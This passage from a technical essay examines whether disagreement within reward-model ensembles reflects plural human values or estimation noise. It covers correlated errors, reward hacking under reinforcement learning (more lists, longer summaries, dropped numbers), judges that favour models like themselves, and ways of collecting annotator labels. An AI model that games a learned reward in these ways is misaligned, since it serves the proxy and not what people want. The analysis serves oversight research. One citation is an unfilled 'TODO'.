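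Under the variance formula, both populations have a total label variance of 0.576 × 0.424, or about 0.244. With 25 labels per member, about 0.010 of this is epistemic and 0.234 aleatoric. With 2,500 labels, the epistemic part falls to 0.0001. But someone who knew each person's margin could apply the same formula to population 1 with people in place of ensemble members. The average variance within a person is 0.881 × 0.119, or about 0.105, and the variance between people is 0.6 × 0.4 × (0.881 − 0.119)², or about 0.139. Differences between people therefore account for 57 per cent of the label variance in population 1 and none of it in population 2. The usual split counts the variance between people as aleatoric, so in this example member disagreement, which estimates only the epistemic part, does not measure value plurality at all.

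If the labels are exactly even, splits do persist however many labels the members get. Each member then ranks A first half the time, and five members agree only one time in sixteen. But evenly split labels can come from indifference as easily as from firm opposing preferences. Frequent splits also require a very close tie. With 2,500 labels per member, the share favouring A typically varies by one percentage point between members, so groups with margins of +2 and −2 would have to be within about a point of equal size for members to split often.

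Telling the populations apart requires some record of who gave which label, such as repeated answers from the same annotator to the same question. Several labels per item are not enough if nobody knows why they differ. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), which examined labels of hateful and offensive posts, acknowledges that when three annotators split two to one, one of them may have misread the post. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measures ensemble spread and variation between annotations separately, which is better than using one as a proxy for the other. But it treats the annotations as noisy samples of a single reward, so a real division among annotators would still count as noise.

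Language models that answer questions present a similar problem. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that the usual measures, even in combination, do not separate the two kinds of uncertainty. *An Isotropic Approach* cites evidence that estimates of the epistemic part become nearly useless once the labels vary. According to *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a model may consistently answer just one reading of an ambiguous question, which makes its uncertainty look low. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) avoids this by estimating ambiguity from the possible readings of a question, without generating answers. None of this work tested reward models, but the five members' agreement about population 1 is misleading in the same way.

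### Comparisons that more of the same labels leave open

In the two-population example, collecting more labels on the same pair removes the disagreement. But an assistant mostly produces responses that nobody has labelled, and members that agree on the labelled pairs may generalise differently to those responses. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) traces this to inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to generalise in one way rather than another. Models that predict equally well on familiar data can have different inductive biases, which lead to different predictions on unfamiliar data.

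Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each task and size. The models were about equally accurate on pairs like those in the training data, but they diverged on pairs from other sources. When two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time, at every model size, for both summaries and helpful answers. Some of these disagreements may have been between responses of nearly equal quality. Still, models that shared a pretraining seed agreed substantially more, so the rankings depended partly on the random seed used to pretrain the underlying language model.

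The standard split counts this disagreement as epistemic because the right data would remove it. Someone who wants to read the ensemble as an admissible set could object that "the right data" assumes too much. On this view, people express their values in judgments, which the labels record. If two reward functions fit every judgment people have made, nothing in the values they have expressed favours one function over the other. When the functions disagree about a new kind of response, the values themselves are unsettled, and each function is a permissible way to extend them.

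This argument fits some cases well, such as when a user asks an assistant to speak in the voice of their dead mother. Many people would have no settled view about how the assistant should respond, and asking them might lead them to form an opinion rather than reveal one they already had. If so, there may be no hidden preference that more data could uncover.

The argument also finds support in the debate about Rashomon sets, which are sets of models that fit the same data about equally well. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) follows the philosophers Creel and Hellman in calling a model arbitrary only if it fails to serve the decision-maker's purposes, and concludes that no model in a Rashomon set is arbitrary by that definition. This view is close to Levi's idea of a permissible value function.

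But equal accuracy on old cases shows only that the models serve the purpose on those cases. A member that rewards length alone may fit every existing label yet serve nobody's purposes when it scores a new, padded answer. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes an underspecified reward as one that leaves open which behaviour the user intended to reward. This assumes that the user did intend something, which seems right in the case of padding.

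A more basic problem is that disagreement between members does not depend on what people value in the unlabelled cases. If two communities gave identical labels, but one hates padded answers and the other doesn't mind them, ensembles trained on the two sets of labels would have the same distribution and would split on the same new answers equally often. Changing the training procedure, however, can change which comparisons the members disagree on without changing anyone's values. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) treats the degree of underspecification as an indication of how much arbitrary and random factors determine what a model learns. In medical prediction, *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found that models with higher capacity can be both more accurate and more consistent with one another. If a larger network removes a disagreement while the labels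 stay the same, that disagreement probably did not come from the people who gave the labels.

Language models learn from human writing, which is full of value judgments, so if ensemble members were pretrained on text from different communities, their disagreements might reflect something about those communities. Someone would have to choose deliberately which communities to represent, and ordinarily varying the seed does not involve that choice. In the experiment by Eisenstein and colleagues, the seeds picked random samples of one corpus, so no member was pretrained on the writing of a particular community.

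The argument for plurality is therefore right that values can be open where labels are missing, but it gives no reason to think that an ensemble's splits show where values are open. An ensemble could split as widely over padding, where values are not open, as over the dead mother's voice, where they are. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) calls conflicting predictions within a Rashomon set a form of arbitrariness, but adds that arbitrariness is not always bad and that deliberate randomness can keep every decision-maker from making the same choice. Even where randomness is harmless and permissible, that does not show whether people's values are divided.

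### A test with known label noise

If disagreement between members estimates ignorance, it should at least be larger where the ensemble is more wrong. Gleave and Irving tested this in 2022 on human comparisons of summaries, using models with 117 million to 1.3 billion parameters, which were small even then.

They started with active learning, in which the learner chooses the examples for people to label. From a pool of 92,858 comparisons, the ensemble could pick 4,096. At each step it saw 16 random comparisons and chose one. The researchers tried three ways of choosing:

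- Uncertainty sampling picks the comparison whose predicted label is closest to a coin toss, whatever the reason.
- Maximum variance picks the comparison on which the members' predicted probabilities vary most.
- Thompson sampling picks one member at random and takes the example that this member scores highest.

None of these methods did significantly better than choosing pairs at random. This was surprising because a similar method had helped in about three quarters of the tasks in simulated robotics and Atari games. Uncertainty sampling failed because label noise varied widely between comparisons and was often large enough to outweigh the epistemic uncertainty, so the method tended to choose pairs on which another label would teach the model little. Maximum variance was meant to avoid this problem, but it failed too.

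Gleave and Irving could not tell from human labels alone whether the members' variance was a poor estimate or some other part of the method was at fault. So they trained a reward model on the full set of human comparisons and used it as an oracle, drawing new labels at random from its predicted probabilities so that the true probability of every label was known exactly. They trained ensembles on part of this artificial data and measured the error on each comparison by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the ensemble's prediction matches the oracle's and grows as the two differ more. The rank correlation between this error and the variance of the members' predictions was 0.25 with 3 members and reached 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained at most about 13 per cent of the variance in error.

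A perfect correlation was not possible, because even someone who knew exactly how large an error to expect on each comparison could not predict the actual errors, which are partly luck. If the expected errors were all about the same size, the correlation would be near zero even then. The rise from 0.25 to 0.36 also suggests that a handful of members gives only a rough estimate of the spread. Gleave and Irving, who tested only one task, speculated that thousands of members might be enough.

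Still, the test favoured ensembles in one respect, because a single oracle produced all the labels, as if everyone in the population had the same margin on each pair. Even without plural values to confuse the measurement, the members' disagreement was only a weak guide to error. The averaged predictions, by contrast, were well calibrated against the real human labels. When they gave one summary a 70 per cent chance of winning, annotators preferred it about 70 per cent of the time. This calibration is useful, but it cannot distinguish the two populations described earlier, because a prediction of 57.6 per cent is perfectly calibrated for both.

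### Ten members on one frozen network

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan developed the ten-model ensemble whose members scored the Superman answer so differently. In *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, they also measured its disagreement more broadly, using four subsets of RewardBench, a benchmark in which each prompt comes with an accepted and a rejected response. For each prompt, they computed the variance across the ten models of the accepted response's score and of the margin between the two responses' scores. Scores are on a scale from 1 to 20.

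| RewardBench subset | Score, mean variance | Margin, mean variance | Score, median variance | Margin, median variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 | 3.81 | 1.38 |
| Chat-Hard | 4.95 | 0.80 | 4.53 | 0.24 |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 | 5.14 | 0.85 |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 | 4.44 | 0.01 |

Most of the spread in the scores cancels when one response's score is subtracted from the other's. If each member's errors on the two responses were unrelated and equally large, the margin would have twice the variance of the score, or about 8.4 on Chat and 9.4 on Reasoning. The margin's actual variance averages 2.37 on Chat and 0.09 on Reasoning. These variances don't measure how often members disagreed about which response was better. On a typical Chat prompt, the margins have a standard deviation of about 1.2, so reversals would be common if the average margin were 0.5 and rare if it were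 5.

In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, which describes the same ensemble, Banerjee and colleagues argue that the variance of the margins shows that members differ by more than constant offsets. They conclude that the disagreement is "meaningful variance in learned preferences, rather than superficial noise". They are right about the offsets, but their conclusion goes further than the evidence, because members can also differ in other superficial ways.

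The ten members shared one network. Banerjee and colleagues first trained Gemma-2B-IT, a language model with about two billion parameters, together with a single reward head on roughly 50,000 preference pairs. They then froze the network, attached nine more heads and trained all ten on the same data. Every member therefore received the same embedding of a response, and the members could differ only in their heads, which had 2,048 weights each, or 20,480 in total.

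Linear heads trained on the same embeddings with the usual weight penalty would have converged to nearly the same weights if training had gone on long enough. Training lasted 2,060 steps, or half a pass through the data, with a learning rate that started at 0.00001 and fell from there. The optimiser, AdamW, usually moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate in one step, so each weight could move by roughly 0.01 in total. New heads of this size commonly start with random weights of about 0.01 to 0.02. If these did too, much of each head's random starting point remained after training.

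Leftover randomness of this kind would produce a pattern much like the one in the table. Let each head's weights be a shared vector plus random leftovers with variance s² per weight, and let z_A and z_B be the embeddings of the two responses. Then the variance across heads is

s²‖z_A‖² for the score of A, and s²‖z_A − z_B‖² for the margin.

The variance of the score depends only on the length of the embedding, which would explain why it is similar on all four subsets. The variance of the margin depends on how far apart the two embeddings are. Two pieces of code that differ by a single bug would have nearly the same embedding, so the ten heads would nearly agree on the margin between them, however much the bug mattered. This might be why the margins vary so little on Reasoning, and why they vary less on Chat-Hard than on Chat. If disagreement tracked difficulty, we would expect them to vary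 more on Chat-Hard. On this account, the spread measures how different two responses are in the frozen network's embedding. We could learn almost nothing from it about what people value, and little about how much the labels had left open.

The variance can still be useful. Banerjee and colleagues built a second ensemble by putting 20 heads on a smaller language model, this time training all of its layers as well. They then fine-tuned other language models on its rewards, giving less weight to rewards on which the heads disagreed. With the loosest limit on how far a model could move from its starting point, Qwen2.5-7B ended up worse than it started 64 per cent of the time without the weighting and 5 per cent of the time with it. For the smaller Pythia-1.4B, the figures were 38 and 25 per cent. So the variance seems to contain some information about which rewards are unreliable. But the researchers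 judged "worse" by a separate reward model that they treated as the one true reward. The experiment therefore supports reading disagreement as estimation noise and does not test whether it reflects plural values.

Heads that share a network can also share its errors, and when they do, their scores don't disagree. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) proves that an ensemble's scores alone are not enough to identify these shared errors.

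## Errors that all members share

The unanimity rule settles a comparison when every member ranks the same response higher. But the members may agree only because they share an error. In the necklace example, only the long answer is a numbered list. If every member has learned to overrate lists, they will all rank the long answer higher, and the rule will settle a comparison on which the annotators disagreed.

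Shared errors matter most when developers train a language model on the rewards. Training favours whatever scores highly, so the language model increasingly produces responses that the reward model overrates. Researchers call this reward hacking. Averaging over an ensemble protects against it if the members overrate different things, but not if they all overrate the same thing.

### Where ensembles failed

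Eisenstein and colleagues tested this protection with their 25 reward models for each task and model size. The models were about equally accurate on familiar pairs but often picked different responses as the best of 16. For summaries of Reddit posts, two of the largest models picked the same response 40 per cent of the time if they came from different pretraining runs and 57 per cent of the time if they came from the same run. Two models picking at random would agree about 6 per cent of the time.

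Averaging benefits from this diversity. The researchers had reward models pick the best of 64 summaries and compared each pick with an ordinary output of the same language model. Picks by a single reward model won 85.3 per cent of the time. Picks by the average of five models that differed only in fine-tuning seed won 87.3 per cent, and picks by the average of five that differed in pretraining seed won 90 per cent.

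Eisenstein and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train language models on the rewards, and looked for ways in which the responses had changed.

- In chat, the share of answers containing a list rose to roughly 50 per cent. In the human comparisons, only about 8 per cent of answers had that format.
- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, and so did their overlap with the wording of the original post.
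- In news summaries, where the reward was for factual consistency with the article, the text became shorter and the share of numbers in it fell sharply. Leaving out a number is a safe way to avoid getting it wrong.

These changes all occurred with the average of five models from different pretraining runs, the most diverse ensemble in the study. The researchers conclude that every member rated the changes as improvements. The evidence is a little weaker for lists, since only three of the five members produced a comparable rise when used alone.

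The human labels explain some of these changes better than others. Annotators slightly preferred longer summaries, so the members learned a real preference, which training then exaggerated. But lists were about as common among the rejected chat answers as among the preferred ones. The members may have associated lists with some other quality that annotators liked, or their preference for lists may have come from pretraining. Using five pretraining seeds was not enough to remove it.

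The members agree so firmly about responses unlike any in their training data because, Eisenstein and colleagues suggest, they extrapolate in the same direction. Suppose five members have learned to add 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 points for every extra hundred words. If one answer is a thousand words longer than another and otherwise equal, their margins in its favour run from 8 to 12. The members disagree about the size of the bonus, but the unanimity rule depends only on the margin's sign. Subtracting the variance of the margins from their average would not help much either, because the variance is 2 and the average is 10.

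### Why an earlier experiment was more encouraging

Two months earlier, Coste and colleagues had reached a more optimistic conclusion. They sampled up to 12,500 responses to each prompt and used an ensemble to pick the best. With the two cautious rules, which use the lowest score or subtract a multiple of the variance, the quality of the chosen response did not decline as the number of responses grew. With the plain average, quality eventually declined, but only when a quarter of the training labels were wrong.

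The cautious rules also helped in reinforcement learning, though Coste and colleagues had to add a small penalty for moving away from the original language model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large to prevent the same decline, and performance suffered. When they trained on the plain average with noisy labels, the variance among members grew about two and a half times. Training apparently found responses that only some members overrated, so these errors could be detected from the members' disagreement.

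Greater diversity cannot explain the better result, because these members differed only in their fine-tuning seed. The result more likely came from how the experiment defined quality. A reward model with 7 billion parameters, which the researchers called the gold model, supplied all the training labels and also measured the final results, so the experiment could detect only the members' departures from that model. If the gold model overrated lists, for example, the experiment would not count the same bias in the members as an error.

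The label noise was also less systematic than human error often is. The researchers flipped a quarter of the labels at random, which favours no feature over any other. An annotator who skims two answers, by contrast, may take the longer one to be more thorough, and every member trained on that annotator's labels can learn the same bias.

Eisenstein and colleagues add that the earlier study tracked quality during training runs of a fixed length, so the language models might have scored higher with more training. They trained to near convergence at each penalty strength, which gives hacks more time to appear. The two studies are compatible if ensembles are good at removing errors specific to one member but poor at removing errors that all members share.

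### How much error the average keeps

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* puts this in terms of covariance. Suppose an ensemble has J members, and member j gives a response of true quality q the score q + e_j, where e_j is that member's error. (This omits the members' offsets for each prompt, which do not affect rankings.) Each error has mean zero and variance σ², and the average correlation between two members' errors is ρ.

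The variance of an average of J errors is the sum of their J variances and J(J − 1) covariances, divided by J². The average score therefore has an error ē with variance

Var(ē) = σ² (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

Now let D be the disagreement about a response, measured as the average squared distance between each member's score and the ensemble's average. Its expected value is

E[D] = σ² (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J.

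The two quantities add up to σ². Whatever part of a member's error does not show up as disagreement remains in the average. The benefit of averaging can also be expressed as an effective number of members,

J_eff = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ),

which is the number of members with independent errors that would give an equally accurate average. The table sets σ² to 1.

| Members | Correlation of errors | Effective members | Error variance of the average | Expected disagreement |
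|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 1.47 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.6 | 1.66 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

When members' errors have a correlation of 0.6, five members are equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, and adding another 95 raises that number by less than 0.2. The limit is 1/ρ, or about 1.67. The last column shows that disagreement is lowest in the row where the average is least accurate. For members of a given quality, low disagreement is a sign that their errors are correlated.

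When an ensemble picks the best of K responses, it tends to pick one whose quality it overestimates, and the same quantities limit the size of that overestimate. If the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the paper proves that the expected overestimate, not counting the offset, is at most √(2v log K). For normally distributed errors, v is the variance of the error in the ensemble's average. This bound is 55 per cent lower for five independent members than for a single member, but only 18 per cent lower if the five members' errors have a correlation of 0.6.

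Correlated errors also make unanimity weaker evidence that a ranking is correct. If the correct margin between two responses is 1, and each of five members misjudges it by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 1, each member ranks the pair wrongly about 16 per cent of the time. About one unanimous verdict in 4,200 would be wrong if the errors were independent, compared with about one in 27 if every two members' errors had a correlation of 0.6.

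### Why scores alone cannot reveal a shared error

These formulas require ρ, which we cannot determine from the members' scores. Suppose all five members give the long necklace answer a margin of 1 over the short one. People may prefer the long answer by that much, in which case the members are right, or they may prefer the short answer by 1, in which case every member overrates the long answer by 2. The scores and the disagreement are the same in both cases.

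In general, the members' scores do not determine the error they share. Let h be any nonzero function of the prompt and response that averages zero over the possible responses to each prompt. If we replace the true quality q with q + h and every member's error e_j with e_j − h, the shared error changes but no score does, because each score is the sum of quality and error. This holds for any number of members, so adding more would not help. To find the shared error, we need either information from outside the ensemble or assumptions about the errors.

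The proof assumes a single true quality. The population that split 60 to 40 over two responses had two, yet members trained on enough pooled labels nearly always agreed that A was better. By the minority's values, they all made the same error. Leaving an admissible value function out of the set is therefore also a kind of shared error.

### Measurements on real reward models

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* also estimates the effective number of members for real ensembles. The models were three versions of DeBERTa, one Gemma and one Mistral, and a Llama reward model stood in for the true quality. The effective number was about 1.5 for four members drawn from all three families, and between 1.09 and 1.16 for pairs of DeBERTa models.

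When one DeBERTa model picked the best of 32 responses, it overestimated the chosen response by 1.19 on a standardised scale for one language model and 1.27 for another. With an ensemble of four models, the overestimates fell to 0.80 and 0.69. The quality of the chosen responses improved less, as their shortfall from the best available response fell from 1.80 to 1.62 for the first language model and from 1.72 to 1.45 for the second. The audit included only one ensemble of four, so part of the change may come from which models were added, not just how many.

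These estimates also depend on the accuracy of the Llama model's scores. The audit measured each member's error by subtracting the Llama model's score, so any random error in that score entered every member's measured error and looked like a shared error. In a simulation where the average's error had a true variance of 0.625, using an outside judge with a noise variance of 1 raised the estimate to 1.626. Two outside judges can correct for this if their errors are independent of each other and of the members' errors, and in the simulation they brought the estimate back to 0.623. The audit had only one outside judge, the Llama model, so the true effective number may be higher than 1.5. It could also be lower if the Llama model shared the members' mistakes.

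A separate check suggests that a good outside model for judging an ensemble is hard to find. It compared how two reward models from different families, Llama and Mistral, ranked responses that neither had been used to select. Their rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on school maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where they tended slightly towards opposite orders. On these prompts, where people's values are also most likely to differ, the two models would support contradictory conclusions about an ensemble's errors.

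Another audit used maths problems, whose known answers removed the need for a learned judge. It gave every combination of the five reward models the same 32 attempts at each problem, all by a small language model whose attempts were correct only 3 per cent of the time. Averaging all five models' scores picked a correct attempt on 10 per cent of the test problems, although about 37 per cent of the problems had at least one. The average's success rate was 2.8 percentage points higher than that of the individual models (95 per cent interval 0.3 to 5.8). Five methods that chose or combined the scores in more elaborate ways did not reliably beat the plain average.

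### Different companies, similar mistakes

If members with the same pretraining make the same mistakes, an obvious remedy is to use models from different companies. Most of the evidence on this comes from language models that answer questions or judge responses when prompted, rather than from reward models.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company agreed somewhat more, and so did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed.

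Random choice is a baseline that understates how often models would pick the same wrong answer, since some wrong answers are more plausible than others. Some answer keys may also be wrong, so two models that agree on the right answer could be counted as making the same mistake. But plausible wrong answers are themselves a source of shared error, and explaining why the members chose them does not protect the ensemble.

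In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli took the majority's answer as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. By the formula for effective members, the nine models were worth 2.18 independent votes, and adding more similar models could not raise that above about 2.6.

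All nine models gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items, and 9.1 per cent of those answers were wrong. A rule that treats unanimous verdicts as settled would have accepted these errors. If the models' errors had been independent, about 0.02 per cent of the unanimous answers would have been wrong. The unanimous answers were still more reliable than the majority vote on the other items, which was right only 63 per cent of the time.

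Choosing models from different families hardly helped. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kohli kept only the best model from each family, the effective number of votes fell to 1.93. The nine models were also worth just 1.99 votes on pairs of responses from RewardBench, a task much closer to what a reward model does than questions about sentences. Their majority vote there was right 92.7 per cent of the time, compared with 95.5 per cent for the best single model.

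People disagreed about many of the sentence items, so an answer that differs from the majority's may be a reasonable minority reading rather than an error. As a partial check, Kohli's data can be restricted to the 179 items where at least 80 per cent of annotators agreed. The effective number on those items was 2.67, higher but still far from nine. Across all the items, disagreement among the models had a correlation of only 0.30 with disagreement among people, so even an ensemble drawn from seven families was a poor guide to where people disagree.

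Newer models will probably not solve this by being better. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much two models agree beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance. If c_obs is the agreement they observed and c_exp is the agreement they would expect from independent models with the same accuracy, the measure is

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

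The similarity measure is 0 for independent models and 1 for models that always agree. It also uses the probability each model gives to every answer, so two models that make different mistakes do not count as similar. The researchers found that similarity increased with capability. Like Kim and colleagues' results, this suggests that as models improve in other ways, they may become less useful as checks on one another.

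### Values inherited from the base model

Reward models built on the same family of language models can also share a bias towards certain values. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten prominent reward models built on the Llama and Gemma families. They used each reward model to score every word in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than Gemma-based models did, while Gemma-based models favoured words about relationships, such as "friends". One developer had trained a Llama-based and a Gemma-based reward model on the same preference data, yet the Llama-based model gave its top score to "Freedom" and the Gemma-based model gave its top scores to variants of "Love".

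To rule out other explanations, the researchers trained their own reward models on both base models with identical data and settings. The gap between the two narrowed over the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. Larger datasets shrank it further, and about 100,000 comparisons removed most of it. But models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both at that size. A pair that another team had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons also kept a large gap, perhaps because that team's method deliberately preserved the base model's ability to generate text. The same difference appeared in the word probabilities of the original pretrained models, before any training on human preferences.

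The members of an ensemble built entirely on Gemma would tend to rank love above freedom, so the question would look settled whether or not the labelers had a view on it.

An ensemble that mixed reward models built on Llama and Gemma would split over whether to put love or freedom first. Human disagreement would not explain the split, because the labels were the same for both bases. The split could still be mistaken for a success of the admissible-set reading, since a reasonable person could put either value first and the ensemble would correctly mark the question as open.

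The split would come from two companies' choices about pretraining, and a different pair of base models might agree on love and freedom but split on something nobody values. Mixing base models is still worthwhile because it can reveal a ranking that depends on the base, though not a tendency that all the available bases share.

### Checks from outside the ensemble

Using a larger or more accurate model as the outside judge is tempting because it is cheap. Whether it works depends on the judge's own errors. Let c be the error that all members share on a response, and let η be the outside judge's error. The shared error then appears to have variance

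Var(c − η) = Var(c) + Var(η) − 2 Cov(c, η).

If the judge makes the same mistake as the members, η equals c and the measured variance is zero. For example, if the judge overrates lists as much as the members do, the measurement will show no error on lists, even if the judge is accurate on everything else.

Eisenstein and colleagues saw signs of this. Their main evaluator was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data as the members. They also prompted PaLM 2, a language model not trained on those data, to compare responses. PaLM 2's comparisons showed more reward hacking than the larger reward model's scores did, with win rates that fell as the trained language models moved further from their starting point. They concluded that an evaluator trained on the members' own data can overestimate performance.

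A judge trained on different data may still be too similar to the model it judges. Kim and colleagues found that judges overstate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark answers without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. In one case, a large Qwen model marked a small Qwen model as right 71 per cent of the time and a large Llama model 67 per cent, although the Llama model was 10 percentage points more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test.

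Known answers avoid this problem where they exist, as in maths or in code that developers can run. They don't help with the necklace question, where the evidence has to come from people. Developers should collect that evidence on pairs that the members rank unanimously, which a method that sends only disputed pairs to annotators would never select. If 9 per cent of unanimous verdicts were wrong, as in Kohli's experiment, a random sample of 50 would almost certainly include at least one wrong verdict. If only one in a thousand were wrong, developers would need a sample of about 3,000 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding one. They should also take the pairs from the language model after it has been trained on the rewards, since that is when the hacks appear.

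Formal guarantees about an ensemble's choices need a lot of data. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* derives an upper limit on how badly an ensemble's choice can go wrong, using pairs of responses whose quality was measured independently of the ensemble. With 80 pairs of maths answers, the limit was no lower than the worst result the scale allowed, so it ruled nothing out. A useful limit would have required about 100,000 pairs.

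Comparing the trained model's responses with the original data is much cheaper because it requires no new labels. Eisenstein and colleagues noticed the spread of lists this way. The comparison works only for features that somebody thinks to measure, and it cannot show whether a change is bad, since people might welcome more lists.

Developers can test that by changing one feature at a time. They could rewrite the short necklace answer as a numbered list without adding information, score both versions, and ask people which they prefer. If every member scores the list higher but people consistently prefer the original, the members share an error about lists. If people disagree about which is better, the members' agreement hides a difference in taste.

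## What preference labels can reveal about the source of disagreement

Asking people which version of the necklace answer they prefer is a good check on an ensemble, but the replies still need interpreting. An even split between the list and the original could mean that people have firm and opposite tastes, that they chose carelessly, or that they had no preference and picked one because the form required it. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out which of these cases developers can tell apart and what extra questions they would have to ask.

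### Three quantities for each comparison

In their model, each annotator has a stable type, which covers anything lasting that affects how the person judges responses, such as values, taste or a way of reading the instructions. The annotator compares responses A and B and answers A, B or neither. The type fixes only the probability of each answer, so the same person may answer differently on another day.

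Let an annotator's lean, m, be the probability that they answer A minus the probability that they answer B. Someone who always chooses A has a lean of 1. Someone who chooses A 70 per cent of the time and B 30 per cent has a lean of 0.4, and someone who never has a preference has a lean of 0. Three quantities then describe the population:

- μ, the average direction, is the mean of m across annotators.
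- τ, the persistent disagreement, is the variance of m between annotators.
- α, the share with no strict preference, is the average probability of answering "neither".

Persistent disagreement, measured by τ, is different from the variance of the labels. If everyone answers by flipping a coin, the labels vary as much as they can, but τ is zero because everyone has the same lean.

Annotation forms often require people to choose A or B. Saravanan and colleagues assume that anyone without a preference then flips a fair coin. If every label comes from a new, anonymous annotator, the probability of a label for A is (1 + μ)/2, so enough labels determine μ. The paper's main theorem is that they determine nothing else. Given μ, the other two quantities can take any values that satisfy

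0 ≤ α ≤ 1 − |μ| and 0 ≤ τ ≤ 1 − α − μ².

These limits hold because a person who often answers "neither" cannot lean far towards A or B. For each person, |m| is at most 1 minus their probability of answering "neither", and averaging this over everyone gives the limit on α. Since m² is never larger than |m|, averaging m² gives the limit on τ. Every point in the region is also possible. τ is zero if all annotators are alike, while it reaches its maximum if each one always chooses A, always chooses B or always answers "neither". Mixtures of these two populations give every value in between.

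In the two-population example, where 57.6 per cent of labels favour A, μ is about 0.15. The labels are consistent with any α from 0 to 0.85 and, if α is 0, with any τ from 0 to 0.98.

An even split allows the widest range. Each of these three populations produces one:

| Population | τ | α | Forced labels for A | Annotators who contradict themselves when asked twice | Annotators who abstain if they can |
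|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses at random | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two firm camps of equal size | 1 | 0 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 0 | 1 | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Forced labels have the same distribution in all three populations, so collecting more of them does not help tell the populations apart. Any test that uses these labels to distinguish two of the populations will be wrong at least half the time for one of them. This matters in practice because the populations call for different treatment. It makes sense to average out random choices, but averaging two firm camps produces a verdict that half of the people reject.

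### Asking the same person twice

Repeating a question to the same annotator distinguishes camps with firm preferences from random choice. We can see why by coding a label for A as 1 and a label for B as −1. The product of two labels is then 1 if they agree and −1 if they differ, so the probability that they differ is (1 − m)/2, where m is the average product.

Labels from two different annotators are independent, and their average product is μ². Two labels from one annotator share the same lean, so their average product is m² for that person and μ² + τ across the population. Therefore

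disagreement between annotators = (1 − μ²)/2,
disagreement within annotators = (1 − μ² − τ)/2,

and the first minus the second is τ/2.

In both populations of the running example, two different annotators disagree about 49 per cent of the time. In population 1, where people hold margins of +2 or −2, an annotator contradicts their own earlier label only about 21 per cent of the time. In population 2, where everyone mildly prefers A, it is 49 per cent, the same as between strangers. The gap of 28 percentage points in population 1 gives a τ of 0.56, and the absence of a gap in population 2 gives a τ of zero. (The 0.56 is four times the variance between people of 0.139 calculated earlier, because the labels now run from −1 to 1 instead of from 0 to 1.)

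### Letting people abstain

Asking people to label the same comparison again cannot distinguish random choice from having no preference, because people contradict themselves half the time in both cases. If someone's own values don't settle a comparison, a researcher who relied only on repeated labels would count that plurality as noise.

A "no preference" button lets developers measure α, the share of annotators who press it, and μ, the share who choose A minus the share who choose B. It does not reveal τ, because annotators who choose at random and annotators who firmly prefer A or B all leave the button alone. To learn τ as well, developers need to show the same annotators the same comparison more than once.

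Annotators may abstain because the responses are equally good, because they cannot compare them, or because they refuse to judge. A single abstain button records only how many abstained. Saravanan and colleagues prove that separate buttons for ties and incomparable responses would give the share of each, but this assumes that annotators understand the distinction and use it. It might be more reliable to correct a typo in one response and ask annotators to compare the pair again, because the correction should break a tie but may leave an incomparable pair unranked.

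*TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2025) extends the Bradley-Terry model to learn from ties. If annotators had to use the same button for ties and for incomparable responses, a method like this would learn that incomparable responses are equally good.

Economists have studied how to detect incomplete preferences when people cannot abstain. *Identifying Behavioral Types* (2026) considers people who choose the most conspicuous option among those they rank nothing above. In its example, the types differ in how many of the top options they leave unranked, from one to all four. If the options stand out in reverse order of preference, with the worst most conspicuous, each person picks the lowest of the options they leave unranked, and that one choice reveals how many there are. With several choices from each person, an analyst can also estimate how often they choose at random. This method is difficult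 to use for annotation because somebody must already know the order of preference to arrange the options this way.

### A synthetic test of both remedies

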